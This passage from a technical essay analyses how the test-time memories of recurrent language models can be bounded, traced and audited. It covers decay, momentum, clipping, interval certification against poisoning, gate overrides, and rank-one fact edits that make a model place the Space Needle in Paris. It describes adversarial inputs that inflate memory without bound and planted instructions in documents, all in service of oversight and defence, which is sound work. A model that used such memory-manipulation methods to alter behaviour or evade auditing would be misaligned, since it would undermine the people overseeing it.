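| 0.001 | 100 | 5.1 | 693 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 16 | 6,931 |
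| 0.0000007 | 143,000 | 194 | 990,000 |
| 0 | none | none | never |

The fourth row's limit of 194 is little better than having no decay, because a memory meant to keep half its contents for a million tokens can hardly decay. By the same calculation, a memory without decay that starts empty can reach at most V√(βt/(2 − β)), or 229 after a million tokens. For very long memories, then, an operator gets nearly as good a guarantee by capping session length.

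A minimum is unnecessary if writing is limited relative to decay. If 2θ never exceeds α at the same token, a memory that starts within V stays within V, even when both gates fall to zero together. Attention's output has the same limit. However, the model then can't store anything strongly without erasing an equal share of everything else.

Kimi Delta Attention needs the minimum decay in every channel, because an attacker could write to whichever channel fades most slowly. Kimi K3 sets only a maximum decay. Rounding can also remove the minimum. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so software that stored the surviving fraction in that format would round 0.999 up to 1 and lose a minimum decay of 0.001.

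### Small changes that remove the limit

The algebra so far applies when the rule handles one token at a time. With the chunks that Titans uses, the memory can overcorrect. Suppose 64 tokens in a row produce the same key with a target of zero, again with 2θ = 0.1 and a decay of 0.01. Token by token, the memory's answer for that key would shrink almost to nothing. In a 64-token chunk, the rule computes every correction from the original error, so it subtracts that error nearly five times over. Each such chunk therefore multiplies the answer by −4.2. With chunks of 16 tokens, the same gates are safe. To make the limit hold, a designer must cap the total learning rate in a chunk as well as the rate for each token. Gated DeltaNet avoids the problem because its chunked computation gives the same result as processing tokens one at a time.

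An even smaller change caused trouble in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), which gives the gated delta rule separate gates for erasing and writing. The original rule reads old content with the key and removes it along the same key. The new rule reads with a key whose dimensions are each weighted by their own erase gate, but still makes the change along the original key. All the gates lie between 0 and 1, so it seems that erasing can only shrink the memory.

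An erase step with a separate gate for each dimension can enlarge the memory. Suppose a key points equally along two dimensions, the erase gate is 1 for one and 0 for the other, and the memory holds content of size 1 perpendicular to the key. The original rule would leave this content unchanged. The new rule reads only one of the two dimensions, so it wrongly detects half a unit of content along the key. Subtracting that half unit gives the memory a component along the key that it didn't have before, and its size grows from 1 to about 1.12. *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated steps of this kind can make the memory grow without bound after a single write, even with some decay at every token.

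This also happened in practice. Three of eight pretraining runs on 64,000-token texts failed when the loss became NaN (not a number). Zhang and colleagues replayed one failure, in which the memory overflowed at token 52,736. They then kept the first 64 writes and set all later ones to zero. The memory then faded in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention but kept growing in Gated DeltaNet-2. Another run finished normally although an entry in its memory had reached 3 × 10³⁶. Its training loss showed little sign of the problem, so an auditor relying on the loss would have passed it.

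Their repair applies the square root of the erase gate on both sides, in the reading and in the change. Erasing then never enlarges the memory. With a further term that permits extra writing only where there is decay, they proved that a memory starting at zero satisfies

‖M_T‖ ≤ V√(3T/2)

after T tokens. That allows 443V after 131,072 tokens. Like the calculation for undecayed memories, it grows with the square root of the length and needs no minimum decay.

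Many papers in this field check only a weaker condition, that the eigenvalues of each step are at most 1 in size. Eigenvalues show what would happen if the same step were repeated forever, but in a real text every step is different. The eigenvalues of Gated DeltaNet-2 were all within this limit, and its memory still exploded. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) chooses between two ways of computing a write that are equivalent in the exact version of its method. In the approximation it uses to save computation, only one of them keeps the eigenvalues within the limit. Even that one reads and writes along different directions, so its eigenvalues don't guarantee that the memory stays bounded.

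### Adding momentum

Momentum keeps moving the memory in the same direction after it reaches its target. If the memory starts at 0, with a key and target of 1, 2θ = 0.5, η = 0.9 and no decay, it goes to 0.5, 1.2, 1.73 and 1.84 before it starts to fall. Without momentum, it would approach 1 and never pass it.

To get a limit, bound the two lines of the Titans rule separately:

‖S_t‖ ≤ η‖S_{t−1}‖ + 2θ(‖M_{t−1}‖ + V)

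‖M_t‖ ≤ (1 − α)‖M_{t−1}‖ + ‖S_t‖

If the memory is to stay within L, the amount added must stay within αL, which is what decay removes at that size. Putting both into the first line gives αL(1 − η) = 2θ(L + V). This has a positive solution only if 2θ is less than α(1 − η), and then

L = 2θV / (α(1 − η) − 2θ)

When the gates vary, the calculation uses the largest θ and η and the smallest α, and the momentum must start within αL. For α = 0.05 and η = 0.5, the threshold for 2θ is 0.025. The limit is 0.67V when 2θ = 0.01, but the argument gives no bound when 2θ = 0.03 because that is above the threshold.

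That doesn't mean the memory diverges at 0.03. The argument doesn't use the fact that the gradient normally pulls a memory back when it has gone too far, and a cleverer proof might. But some condition is necessary, as a larger example shows. Let α be 0.05 and η 0.9, and let the learning-rate gate alternate, with 2θ at 0.5 for two tokens and at 0 for the next eight. The key is always 1 and the target always 0, so there is nothing to store. A memory that starts at 1 is at −3.0 after 10 tokens, 8.3 after 20 and −22.9 after 30, and its magnitude keeps growing at about that rate. The two strong writes push the memory toward zero, and momentum then carries it past zero while the gate is at 0 and the gradient can't correct it. Perhaps no real text would move a trained gate in this way, but a bound for all inputs can't assume that.

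Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) met the problem in *MDN* when they added momentum to the gated delta rule. With unconstrained gates, training could break down numerically. They attribute this to steps that flip the sign of the stored content, which can temporarily amplify the memory even if every eigenvalue is below 1 in size. To prevent this, they cap the write strength at the fraction of the memory that decays and keep the momentum gate above about 0.37. The cap resembles the pairing of writing with decay described above, but their rule also multiplies each gradient by a factor of up to 2 as it enters the momentum, so the separate bounds on memory and momentum give no limit for their model. The evidence for its stability is the successful training of models with 400 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

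### Memories with more than one layer

A two-layer memory with scalar weights returns w₂w₁k for key k. The gradient for each weight contains the other weight, so a large memory produces disproportionately large writes. Suppose both weights equal w, the key is 1 and the target is 0. The error is then w², and the gradient for each weight is 2w³. Decay removes only a fixed share of w, so it can't keep the weights bounded once w is large enough. With 2θ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, weights at 4 shrink toward zero, but weights at 5 jump to −7.55, then to 35.6, then to about −4,460.

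A proof has to show that the memory never enters that zone. If both layers have size at most R, and R² is at most (1 − α)/θ, the correction still shrinks each layer, and new content adds at most 2θVR to its size. If 2θV is also at most α, neither layer can outgrow R. The same algebra applies to two matrices with a ReLU between them, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. But the condition is strict. For V = 1 and a decay of 0.01, 2θ can be at most 0.01, a tenth of the strength used for the single matrix. Momentum would tighten the condition further, and other functions between the layers need their own proofs.

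Clipping the gradient avoids most of this. If the software scales down every gradient whose size exceeds some threshold c, no write can bring in more than θc of new change, however many layers there are. The memory then stays within

L = θ_max c / (α_min(1 − η_max))

This formula includes momentum and puts no condition on the learning rate. With α = 0.05, η = 0.5 and θc = 0.03, the limit is 1.2. The formula also holds for chunked updates if the software clips each token's gradient, because the bound does not depend on the state at which the gradient was computed. Clipping weakens some of the largest surprises, which are what the memory is supposed to record.

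### Following the intervals through gradient descent

Software can also calculate what values the weights might reach. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents Abstract Gradient Training, a method for calculating how far an attacker could shift a trained model by tampering with some of its training data. This problem is mathematically close to calculating where a user's text could move the fast weights.

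The method stores a lower and an upper limit for each weight instead of one value, and the two limits start out equal. For each training example, the software calculates the range of outputs the network could produce with any weights between the limits. It uses this to calculate a range for the error and then works backward through the layers to get a range for every entry of the gradient. If the attacker may have altered up to n examples in a batch, the software assumes, separately for each weight, that the n worst examples were altered. It then subtracts the largest possible gradient from the lower limit and the smallest from the upper limit. The true weights always lie between the limits as long as the attacker stayed within the rules.

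Clipping is essential when the attacker can insert any example, because a single example could otherwise produce a gradient of any size. Sosnin and colleagues clip each entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ, so n inserted examples can change the sum by at most nκ per weight. The guarantee applies only if the actual training uses the same clipping.

The calculated limits tend to move apart much faster than the weights could. For example, if a memory holds one number between 0.4 and 0.6, the key and target are both 1, and θ = 0.1, then the gradient lies between −1.2 and −0.8. The rule therefore adds between 0.08 and 0.12, which gives new limits of 0.48 and 0.72. But a memory at 0.4 would actually move to 0.52, and one at 0.6 would move to 0.68, so the real range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16. The calculated range widens to 0.24 because the method combines the lowest memory with the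 gradient that belongs to the highest one. After ten such steps, the calculated width is 1.24 and the real width is 0.02.

Decay helps only if it is stronger than the writing. With 2θ = 0.1 and a decay of 0.01, the width grows by 9 per cent per token, or by a factor of more than 10³⁷ over a thousand tokens. The algebra for a single matrix does better because it accounts for the same memory appearing in both places.

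*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) measures this looseness in a small experiment. The model had 10 parameters and 128 training examples, and the attacker could flip one label. After 14 batches, the widths of the ten parameters' intervals added up to 339.7. An exact optimization over the whole of training gave 15.3, which matched the result of trying every possible flip. The intervals took about 2 seconds to compute, and the exact method took 54 minutes. When the exact method handled one batch at a time and passed only intervals on to the next, the total was still 198.5, so much of the looseness comes from discarding information between batches about how the weights depend on one another.

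The larger models that Sosnin and colleagues certified are still tiny by the standards of language models:

- For household electricity use, they trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 units and obtained useful limits on the error even when the attacker could slightly alter every example. More layers, wider layers and higher learning rates all loosened the limits.
- On handwritten digits with some labels flipped, the method beat one earlier technique when there were few flips. It never beat another, which trains an ensemble of 3,000 models and took about 20 hours where the intervals took seconds.
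- For retinal scans, they fine-tuned only the last part of a small image network, with 6,000 scans per batch. About 600 wrong labels per batch were enough to bring the guaranteed accuracy down to that of the model before fine-tuning.
- For a network that steers a car from camera images, they again trained only the final layers, and the guaranteed error got worse as the number of suspect labels rose.

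Useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. A fast-weight memory instead takes many steps on small batches. With chunks of 16 tokens, a million-token text takes 62,500 steps, and a hostile user may have written every token. If so, the interval method gives no stronger guarantee than clipping alone. It would suit a narrower task, such as calculating how much a few hostile sentences in an otherwise known document could change the memory.

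### Rank, number of weights and information

An auditor might prefer to limit the number of changeable weights rather than their size, because the design fixes the number, which makes it the easiest thing to check. The larger model of Zhang and colleagues has 20 layers, each with 16 memories of 128 by 128 entries, which gives about 5.2 million fast weights in a model of 1.6 billion parameters, or a third of one per cent. This shows where changes can happen, but the number is the same whether the entries are near zero or at 10³⁶.

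Rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix. Each write to a matrix memory adds one value times one key, which has rank one, so a memory that starts empty has rank at most ten after ten writes. The rank of a 128-by-128 memory can never exceed 128. This limits how many unrelated pairs of key and value the memory can hold exactly, but not how strong they are. The attack with perpendicular keys can use the same value every time, which keeps the rank at one while the memory grows to a size of 100. Zhang and colleagues also tracked effective rank, which counts only directions of substantial size. In the run that failed, it fell to nearly one well before the overflow. A cap on rank would not have flagged this, but an alarm for a sudden fall in effective rank might have been useful.

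Limits on information are even looser. At 16 bits per entry, those 5.2 million weights can hold 84 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so a text of 65,536 tokens contains less than a million bits. In principle the memory could hold the text 85 times over, though real models recall far less than that. A harmful instruction of 20 tokens needs at most 300 bits, so any cap low enough to exclude it would also exclude most of what the memory is meant to store.

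Of these limits, only the one on size confines the weights to a bounded region. An auditor could compare that region with one that someone has certified as safe.

### What the limits cost in performance

Zhang and colleagues made the best measurements of the loss in performance, comparing models of about 1.6 billion parameters trained on 83 billion tokens. Besides their own repair, they tested two ways of restraining the gates of Gated DeltaNet-2. D-Clip increases the decay just enough to cancel any stretching in that step. β-Guard pulls the erase gates toward their average when they differ too much. The table shows average scores in per cent. The hybrid models use full attention in every fourth layer.

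| Rule | Nine short tasks | Retrieval from 128,000 tokens | Nine short tasks, hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet-2, unrestrained | 50.4 | 4.8 | 49.9 |
| With D-Clip | 49.1 | 7.0 | 50.3 |
| With β-Guard | 48.9 | 10.8 | 49.7 |
| Stable Gated DeltaNet-2 | 50.4 | 11.6 | 50.5 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 49.0 | 10.0 | 50.4 |

Restraining the gates lowered the purely recurrent model's scores on short tasks by more than a point but improved its retrieval from long texts. In the hybrid, which is closer to what companies release, scores on short tasks changed little in either direction. The main comparison used one starting seed per model, so differences of half a point may be due to chance. The repaired rule did not lower the average score, which suggests that building the limit into the form of the rule can avoid much of the loss caused by clamping it afterwards.

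The evidence on clipping is less clear. Sosnin and colleagues report that a higher clipping threshold improved the guaranteed accuracy in the retinal-scan experiment but lowered the actual accuracy. That experiment used ordinary fine-tuning of a small network, so it provides little evidence about clipping each write in a language model's memory.

Simplifying Titans until the algebra applies lowers its score on long texts. Behrouz and colleagues tested the memory module with one component removed or simplified at a time. The full version scored 92.7 per cent. Replacing the deep memory with a single matrix reduced this to 85.3, and removing momentum reduced it to 87.1. They didn't report a score for the version with both changes, which has the simplest proof.

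Removing decay worsened prediction more than either of those changes did, so this kind of model benefits from forgetting. But none of these experiments imposed a minimum decay, and the harm from one would depend on the length of the text. A minimum of 0.0001 erases about a third of the memory's original contents over 4,000 tokens, the length on which Behrouz and colleagues trained their models. Over 100,000 tokens, it erases almost all of those contents.

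## Testing what the gates and the write objective do

A limit on the memory's size applies no matter what the update rule writes, so an auditor can't use it to learn what the rule stores or how the model uses what is stored. Terms such as "memory," "surprise" and "forgetting" gate describe what the designers intended, though they sound like explanations of what the model does, and nothing in training makes the model match them. If a gate lowers the prediction loss by doing something other than what its name suggests, the outer loop will preserve that behavior.

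In Titans, Behrouz and colleagues intended the decay gate to clear out old contents and the momentum gate to respond to a change of subject, but we have to measure the trained gates to know whether they do.

Researchers don't agree on what to call the gates. Mamba, a family of models with a fixed-size state like that of the gated delta rules, has a gate written Δ, which its designers treat as a selection mechanism. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) calls it a "learned forgetting gate", and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) calls it a "budget for attention". Each name describes part of the formula, in which a large Δ both erases old content and writes more of the current token. The write strength β in Gated DeltaNet similarly controls both erasing and writing, which is why *Gated DeltaNet-2* splits it in two.

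### Retraining with the write reversed

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) tests whether "memory" is the right word for what key-value (KV) binding does. The experiments used LaCT, which updates its fast weights in large chunks, and ViTTT, a design for images. The language model had 760 million parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

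If the inner loop works by storing pairs of keys and values, then reversing it should ruin the model. Liu and colleagues flipped the sign of the writes, so that the inner loop raised its own loss, and retrained the models from scratch. In another experiment they read the memory with the key instead of the query. Neither change did much harm:

| Version | Language, perplexity (lower is better) | New views of a scene, image fidelity in decibels (higher is better) | Image classification, accuracy |
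|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Write reversed | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Query replaced by key | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

They also gave trained models more gradient steps for each write. The inner loop's loss usually fell, but the models got worse at language modeling and at predicting new views of a scene. In a trained LaCT model, the queries and keys had visibly different distributions, so the model was reading its memory with inputs unlike the ones it had used for writing.

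Liu and colleagues conclude that the inner loop in these layers is a learned way of mixing queries, keys and values, rather than a way to memorize and retrieve. On their account, the rest of the network adapts to the mixture it gets during training, and extra steps after training change that mixture, so performance drops. *GradMem* (2026) gives some reason not to generalize from that result. Its model writes a whole passage into a small set of memory vectors in a separate phase, and additional write steps improved its retrieval of stored pairs.

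In the reversal experiment, equal scores after retraining don't show that the model has no memory. A simpler explanation is that a later layer learns to undo the reversal. Suppose the original model stores 3 under some key and a later layer multiplies what it reads by 1. The reversed model stores −3, and training can set the later multiplier to −1, so both models output 3 from memory. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) proves a general version of this. A reversed inner loop gives exactly the same outputs at every step if the last layer's starting weights and the matrix that reads its output both change sign.

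Hu's proof covers a dot-product loss, which LaCT and ViTTT both use. Like the loss in Feng and colleagues' model, it involves no surprise in the Titans sense, so there is no surprise to reverse. Reversal does matter with the squared error that Titans uses, because each reversed write multiplies the old content along the key by 1 − α + 2θ, and the memory can grow without limit if 2θ stays above α. Hu trained a small classifier with a squared error three times in each direction. The normal version reached 79.5 per cent accuracy and the reversed version 70.4 per cent.

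### Changing the rule in a finished model

Retraining shows what a design needs, but an auditor usually has a finished model with a frozen rule and wants to know what that rule does. The auditor can find out by changing the rule and leaving everything else as it is.

Hu did this with released models of the kind Sun and colleagues introduced, in which the memory is a single matrix. Hu used about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, split into 49 passages, and reset the memory for each.

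| Change to the write | Perplexity, 760 million parameters | Perplexity, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Memory's current answer left out | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| The same, with each token's gradient rescaled to its original size | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No writes at all | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Write reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Reversing the writes severely damaged these models, although it was harmless after retraining. The designs differ, but the main reason is that the rest of the network could not adapt. For an auditor, the last two rows are the clearest evidence that the model depends on both the content and the direction of the rule's writes.

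In the second row, which concerns surprise, leaving out the memory's current answer raised perplexity by only about 3 per cent, even though that answer lets the memory correct itself. This is partly because the released code normalizes the answer before computing the error, which fixes its average and overall length. Since the length never changes, it adds only a constant to the squared error, and a constant has no gradient. The correcting term therefore almost vanishes at the start of training, although the loss still looks like an ordinary squared error.

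Training brought some of it back by learning a different scale for each dimension of the answer. In three trained models, the part of the gradient that came from the memory's answer averaged 25 to 32 per cent of the full gradient's length. The rest still depends on the memory indirectly, through the normalization. Hu also checked whether this share could be estimated from the learned scales, which are slow weights, without running the model. The estimates were poor, since the scales and the measured share were only loosely related across the layers of each model, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.51.

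Error correction can still matter. A novel rarely gives a key a new value that contradicts the old one, and removing the correction generally hurt performance more later in each passage. To learn how a model handles corrections, such as a user withdrawing an earlier instruction, an auditor would have to test texts that contain them. Hu recommends inspecting the loss as the code implements it, measuring its gradient on real inputs, and then testing the behavior of interest directly.

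### A record of what each token wrote

Liu and colleagues' theorem is useful to an auditor even if their view of memory is wrong. It applies to any memory whose last layer is linear and bias-free. The earlier layers turn an input x into features φ(x), and the last layer multiplies these features by a matrix W and adds no constant, so the memory returns Wφ(x).

By the chain rule, one gradient step changes W by a vector times the features of the key. The vector, g, is the learning rate times the direction in which the memory's output should move to lower the loss. For the squared error it is 2θ times the difference between the target and the memory's answer. For the dot-product loss it is the learning rate times the value. Adding up all the steps from the starting matrix W_0 gives the output for the query q_t:

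o_t = W_0 φ_t(q_t) + Σ g_i [φ_{i−1}(k_i) · φ_t(q_t)]

The sum runs over every token i up to t. Each token contributes a vector g_i, weighted by how well its key's features match the query's. The subscript on φ shows which state of the earlier layers produced the features. The sum has the form of linear attention, with g_i in place of the value. Momentum only multiplies each g_i by a further factor. Behrouz and colleagues' expansion of the Titans rule shows that, with decay, every later write also shrinks the existing entries.

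An auditor can therefore keep a record of the last layer, with one entry per token, and calculate how much each entry contributes to any later output. If the model gives a suspicious answer, the auditor can use the record to find the passage that the relevant content came from. The record takes up about as much space as the stored keys and values of an ordinary transformer, and the fixed-size memory was meant to avoid that storage. But an operator who has kept the text can rebuild the record when needed instead of storing it.

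The ledger doesn't show what would have happened without a token. Suppose a memory of a single number starts at 0, each write closes half the gap to the target, and the model reads two tokens, each with a target of 4. The first write adds 2 and the second adds 1, so the memory ends at 3. Without the first token, the second would have added 2 and the memory would have ended at 2. The ledger entry for the first token is 2, but removing that token lowers the final memory by only 1. With the dot-product loss and fixed features, the two figures would agree, at least within one layer, because no write depends on the content of another.

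In a memory with several layers, writes also change the earlier layers, so the model reads an old entry using different features from those it used to write it. A later write can therefore change the effect of an old entry without changing the entry itself. Liu and colleagues show that, because of these nested changes, the output can't be reduced to a simple weighted sum of past inputs. Normalizing the weights after each write, as LaCT does, also prevents this reduction.

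The theorem also doesn't cover some designs, such as TTT-E2E, which takes its gradient from the model's final prediction instead of from a key and a value. Liu and colleagues say Titans meets the theorem's conditions, but they didn't test it because they had no code for it.

Two recent tools extend this kind of bookkeeping to Gated DeltaNet. *DeltaTrace* (2026) gives every input token a score by passing the credit for an output backward through the reads, writes and gates. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) tries to find out what the writes contain, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of recurring patterns, each with the same shape as a write. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, Young replaced single writes with the closest-fitting dictionary pattern. In 92.4 per cent of 4,851 cases, this disturbed the model's output less than deleting the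 write did.

Young also derived a formula for how much a small change to the memory will raise or lower a possible next token's score. It multiplies three quantities: the fraction of the change that survives the decay gates until a later query, how well the change matches that query, and how well it matches the token's vector. For eight patterns, the formula's predictions explained a median of 98 per cent of the variation in the measured effects. But on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the replacement test did no better than chance, so the method isn't ready for the models that companies deploy.

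One of Young's comparisons shows that the size of a write is a poor guide to its effect, which matters for the limits on size. Deleting the writes that matched one class of patterns worsened prediction by 0.005 bits per token. Putting in random writes of matching size worsened it by 0.226 bits, more than 40 times as much.

### Removing parts of Titans

Here are the full results of the tests in which Behrouz and colleagues changed one component of the Titans memory module at a time:

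| Version | Perplexity | Reasoning, accuracy | Long texts, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory module | 27.01 | 47.83% | 92.68% |
| No decay | 29.04 | 45.11% | 85.60% |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 45.49% | 87.12% |
| No convolution | 28.73 | 45.82% | 90.28% |
| Single matrix instead of deep memory | 28.49 | 46.97% | 85.34% |
| No fixed task vectors | 27.63 | 46.35% | 92.49% |

Every component helps, but the scores don't show that the components help for the reasons their names suggest. The convolution only blends each token's key, value and query with those of its neighbors, and it has no part in the account of surprise and forgetting. Yet removing it raised perplexity nearly as much as removing momentum did.

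LaCT turned out not to need momentum or a deep memory. Liu and colleagues simplified their language model in cumulative steps. Updating only the last layer of the memory improved perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93, the best result of the series. Removing the normalization of the weights raised it to 16.31, and replacing the deep memory with a single matrix lowered it to 16.23. Perplexity then fell to 16.12 without the learned learning rate for each token and to 15.97 without momentum. The last step removed a procedure that evens out the strength of an update across its directions, leaving plain linear attention. Perplexity rose to 16.80, which is 0.37 worse than the original model and 0.87 worse than the best variant.

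The two sets of results don't contradict each other, since the designs have different losses and LaCT had already lost other parts when its momentum was removed. But an auditor can't apply a finding about momentum from one design to another. In the series, once only the last layer changes and the normalization is gone, the memory is a plain sum of past updates, which is the easiest case for an auditor to trace. That version predicted text slightly better than the original, and its parallel form made training 1.19 times as fast.

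Under the dot-product loss, the learning rate only multiplies the value, so a model without this gate can make the same writes by learning longer or shorter values. Capping the gate would therefore do little to limit the writes unless the designer also capped the length of the values.

There is little outside evidence on Titans. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt it for *Titans Revisited* because Google had released no code. They found that the original description didn't specify several design choices, including whether predictions come from all chunks or only the last, and how many attention layers and heads to use. It also didn't isolate what the updates during use contribute.

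Their small models supported the claim that the memory is useful. On film recommendation, a standard score rose from 0.34 with attention alone to 0.44 with the full design, just short of an established system's 0.45. On filling in missing words, removing the memory lowered accuracy from 5.5 to 5.2 per cent, while an ordinary transformer using similar compute scored 5.6. Splitting the text into chunks made results worse, but larger chunks did better than smaller ones. On temperature forecasts, the memory alone narrowly beat two other systems but fell short of the original paper's figures.

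Di Nepi and colleagues then froze everything except the memory and let it keep learning for 50 passes through a set of news articles. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place, then slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen matrices for keys and values no longer suited the memory as it changed. This is mildly reassuring for an overseer who worries about a Titans model acquiring new abilities in use, but the models were small, and the test measured only average accuracy, which could stay the same even if the memory changed the answer to a particular question.

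### Recording and overriding the gates

A gate is easy to observe because it is a single number for each token, or one for each channel, whereas a transformer spreads the corresponding choices over many attention heads. An auditor can run prose, code, repetitive text and adversarial text through the model and log every gate. The log should include extremes as well as averages, and pair each learning rate with the surprise it multiplied.

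A log alone can still be misleading, as work on Mamba-2 has shown. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by giving them a name, then a phone book, and asking for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models only had to identify the matching entry and retain it, but they often failed when the phone book was long. Putting the word "target" before the matching entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

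The logged gate values separated the right number from the others much more clearly when the marker was present. To find out whether this caused the improvement, Yarden and colleagues recorded the gates for the ten digits of the right number in the marked text, then forced the same values onto the unmarked text. Accuracy rose almost to its level on the marked text. Forcing the gates from the unmarked text onto the marked text brought accuracy down again. Multiplying the ten gates by a constant could make the model nearly perfect or nearly always wrong, depending on the constant.

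So the gates strongly affect what the model remembers, but the trained model didn't use them well. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect, at each layer, whether a token belonged to the right entry. Without the marker, this information took nearly ten layers to become clearly detectable in the token's vector, and several more to show up in the gates. Some of the layers where the gates mattered most came earlier, so the "selection" gate in those layers was not yet selecting by relevance.

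The gate's formula is as simple in Mamba-2 as in the layers of Sun and colleagues, so an auditor can calculate which token vectors would open the gate furthest. It is hard to know which texts produce those vectors, because every layer below helps shape them. Yarden and colleagues had to trace the token's vector up through the network to explain the failure.

The same method would work on the gates of Titans or a gated delta rule. An auditor could fix a gate at its average over a set of texts, which would remove the variation from token to token but keep the overall strength of writing about the same. If the output hardly changes, that variation does little on those texts. Swapping gate values between a harmless document and one with a planted instruction would test whether the gates control how well the model retains the instruction. When one gate controls both erasing and writing, as β does,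 the auditor would have to switch off the two terms separately to tell their effects apart. None of the studies described here overrode individual gates in a trained Titans model.

Unlike the bounds on size, all of these tests cover only the texts that someone tried.

### What happened with learned optimizers

Researchers faced a similar problem earlier with learned optimizers, which are neural networks that replace the usual formula for training another network. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) analyzed four of them in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. Each had learned to solve one kind of small problem, the largest of which was training an image classifier with 82,250 parameters. The optimizers received only the gradient and kept an internal state from step to step.

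Maheswaranathan and colleagues mainly graphed the change in a weight against the gradient, one internal state at a time. For ordinary gradient descent, the graph is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and clipping flattens its ends. The learned optimizers produced all of these shapes, so training had reproduced techniques that engineers already used. The researchers also looked for internal states that would stay the same if the gradient didn't change. Near such a state the optimizer is approximately linear, so they could calculate how long its momentum lasts. In some cases, this matched the best value they had found by tuning ordinary momentum by hand.

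Two of their findings would worry an auditor. First, the learned clipping was soft, and its strength depended on how often large gradients had occurred in training. The optimizer for linear regression, which rarely needed clipping, mostly stayed in the range where the graph is straight. Learned clipping therefore can't replace a hard limit in the code. Second, two of the optimizers changed their learning rate over time even when they received no gradient, because their internal state drifted. A short test would have missed this. Titans' gates don't drift this way, because they depend only on the current token's vector. For any one token, Titans' graph is a straight line by design, with slope −θ and a shift set by the momentum.

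Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledged that they had identified separate mechanisms but had no overall account of how they fit together, and that one of their findings was only a correlation. Learned optimizers have since improved. *Celo2* (2026) reports a fully learned rule that trains a 124-million-parameter language model stably, though how well it carries over to new tasks is sensitive to design details. But according to *OPTScientist* (2026), learned optimizers are still often hard to interpret and sensitive to the tasks they were trained on.

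Some researchers now search directly for rules that people can read. *OPTScientist* looks for optimizers among short programs in a restricted language, which fixes what each part of the program may store and compute. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) builds a rule from simple algebraic terms and favors solutions in which most coefficients are zero, which keeps the formula short. Some candidate formulas quickly drove the weights toward infinity, and the software had to stop those runs early, so even a short rule still needs a proof that its writes stay bounded.

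## Going from a limit on weights to a limit on behaviour

A memory affects the rest of the model only through the vectors the model reads from it. For a matrix memory and queries of length 1, a limit on the memory's size also limits the length of those vectors, and a write that changes the matrix by 0.1 changes the next vector read by at most 0.1. But behaviour depends on the scores the model gives to every possible next token, and the vector passes through all the remaining layers before it affects those scores.

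### How a change can grow from layer to layer

Suppose 20 layers lie above the memory, and each can multiply a change in its input by up to 1.5. A change of 0.1 in the memory can then reach 0.1 × 1.5²⁰, or about 330, at the output. If the scores of the likeliest tokens usually lie within 10 or 20 of each other, a limit of 330 would allow any token to become the likeliest. To keep the change at the output below 1, the auditor would have to keep the change in the memory below 0.0003.

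A factor of 1.5 isn't unusually high. A transformer layer adds its result to its input, so it reaches 1.5 even if its own computation passes on only half of any difference. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) deals with the same problem in a graph neural network, which makes predictions about linked items, such as papers that cite one another. The network has 32 layers, each of which can enlarge a difference by a factor of up to 1.386, so together they can enlarge it by a factor of up to about 34,000.

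They got usable limits by calculating how much each layer amplifies changes near the values it computes for the current input. These local factors can be much smaller than the worst case over all inputs, because the functions inside the layers flatten out for large inputs. But the resulting limit holds only for that input, so the software has to recalculate it every time the network runs.

Most changes grow far less than the worst case allows, since the direction one layer amplifies most is seldom the direction the next layer amplifies most. An auditor can't rely on this, though, because some very small updates have large effects.

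### Small updates that change a lot

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed single facts in a language model by altering one matrix in a middle layer. They could, for instance, make the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the matrix W as a memory. The key k represents the Space Needle, and the value v is a vector that leads the rest of the model to answer "Paris". The edit is

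W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C records which keys are common in Wikipedia text, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible. Without C, and with a key of length 1, the formula becomes W + (v − Wk)kᵀ. This is the delta rule at full strength, so the edit has the same form as a Gated DeltaNet layer's write at each token. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), editing raised accuracy on a set of 10,000 facts from 22.2 to 99.8 per cent. These edits were more precisely aimed than ordinary writes, because Meng and colleagues searched for each value by gradient descent through the whole model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same kind of edit to the slow weights of a recurrent model.

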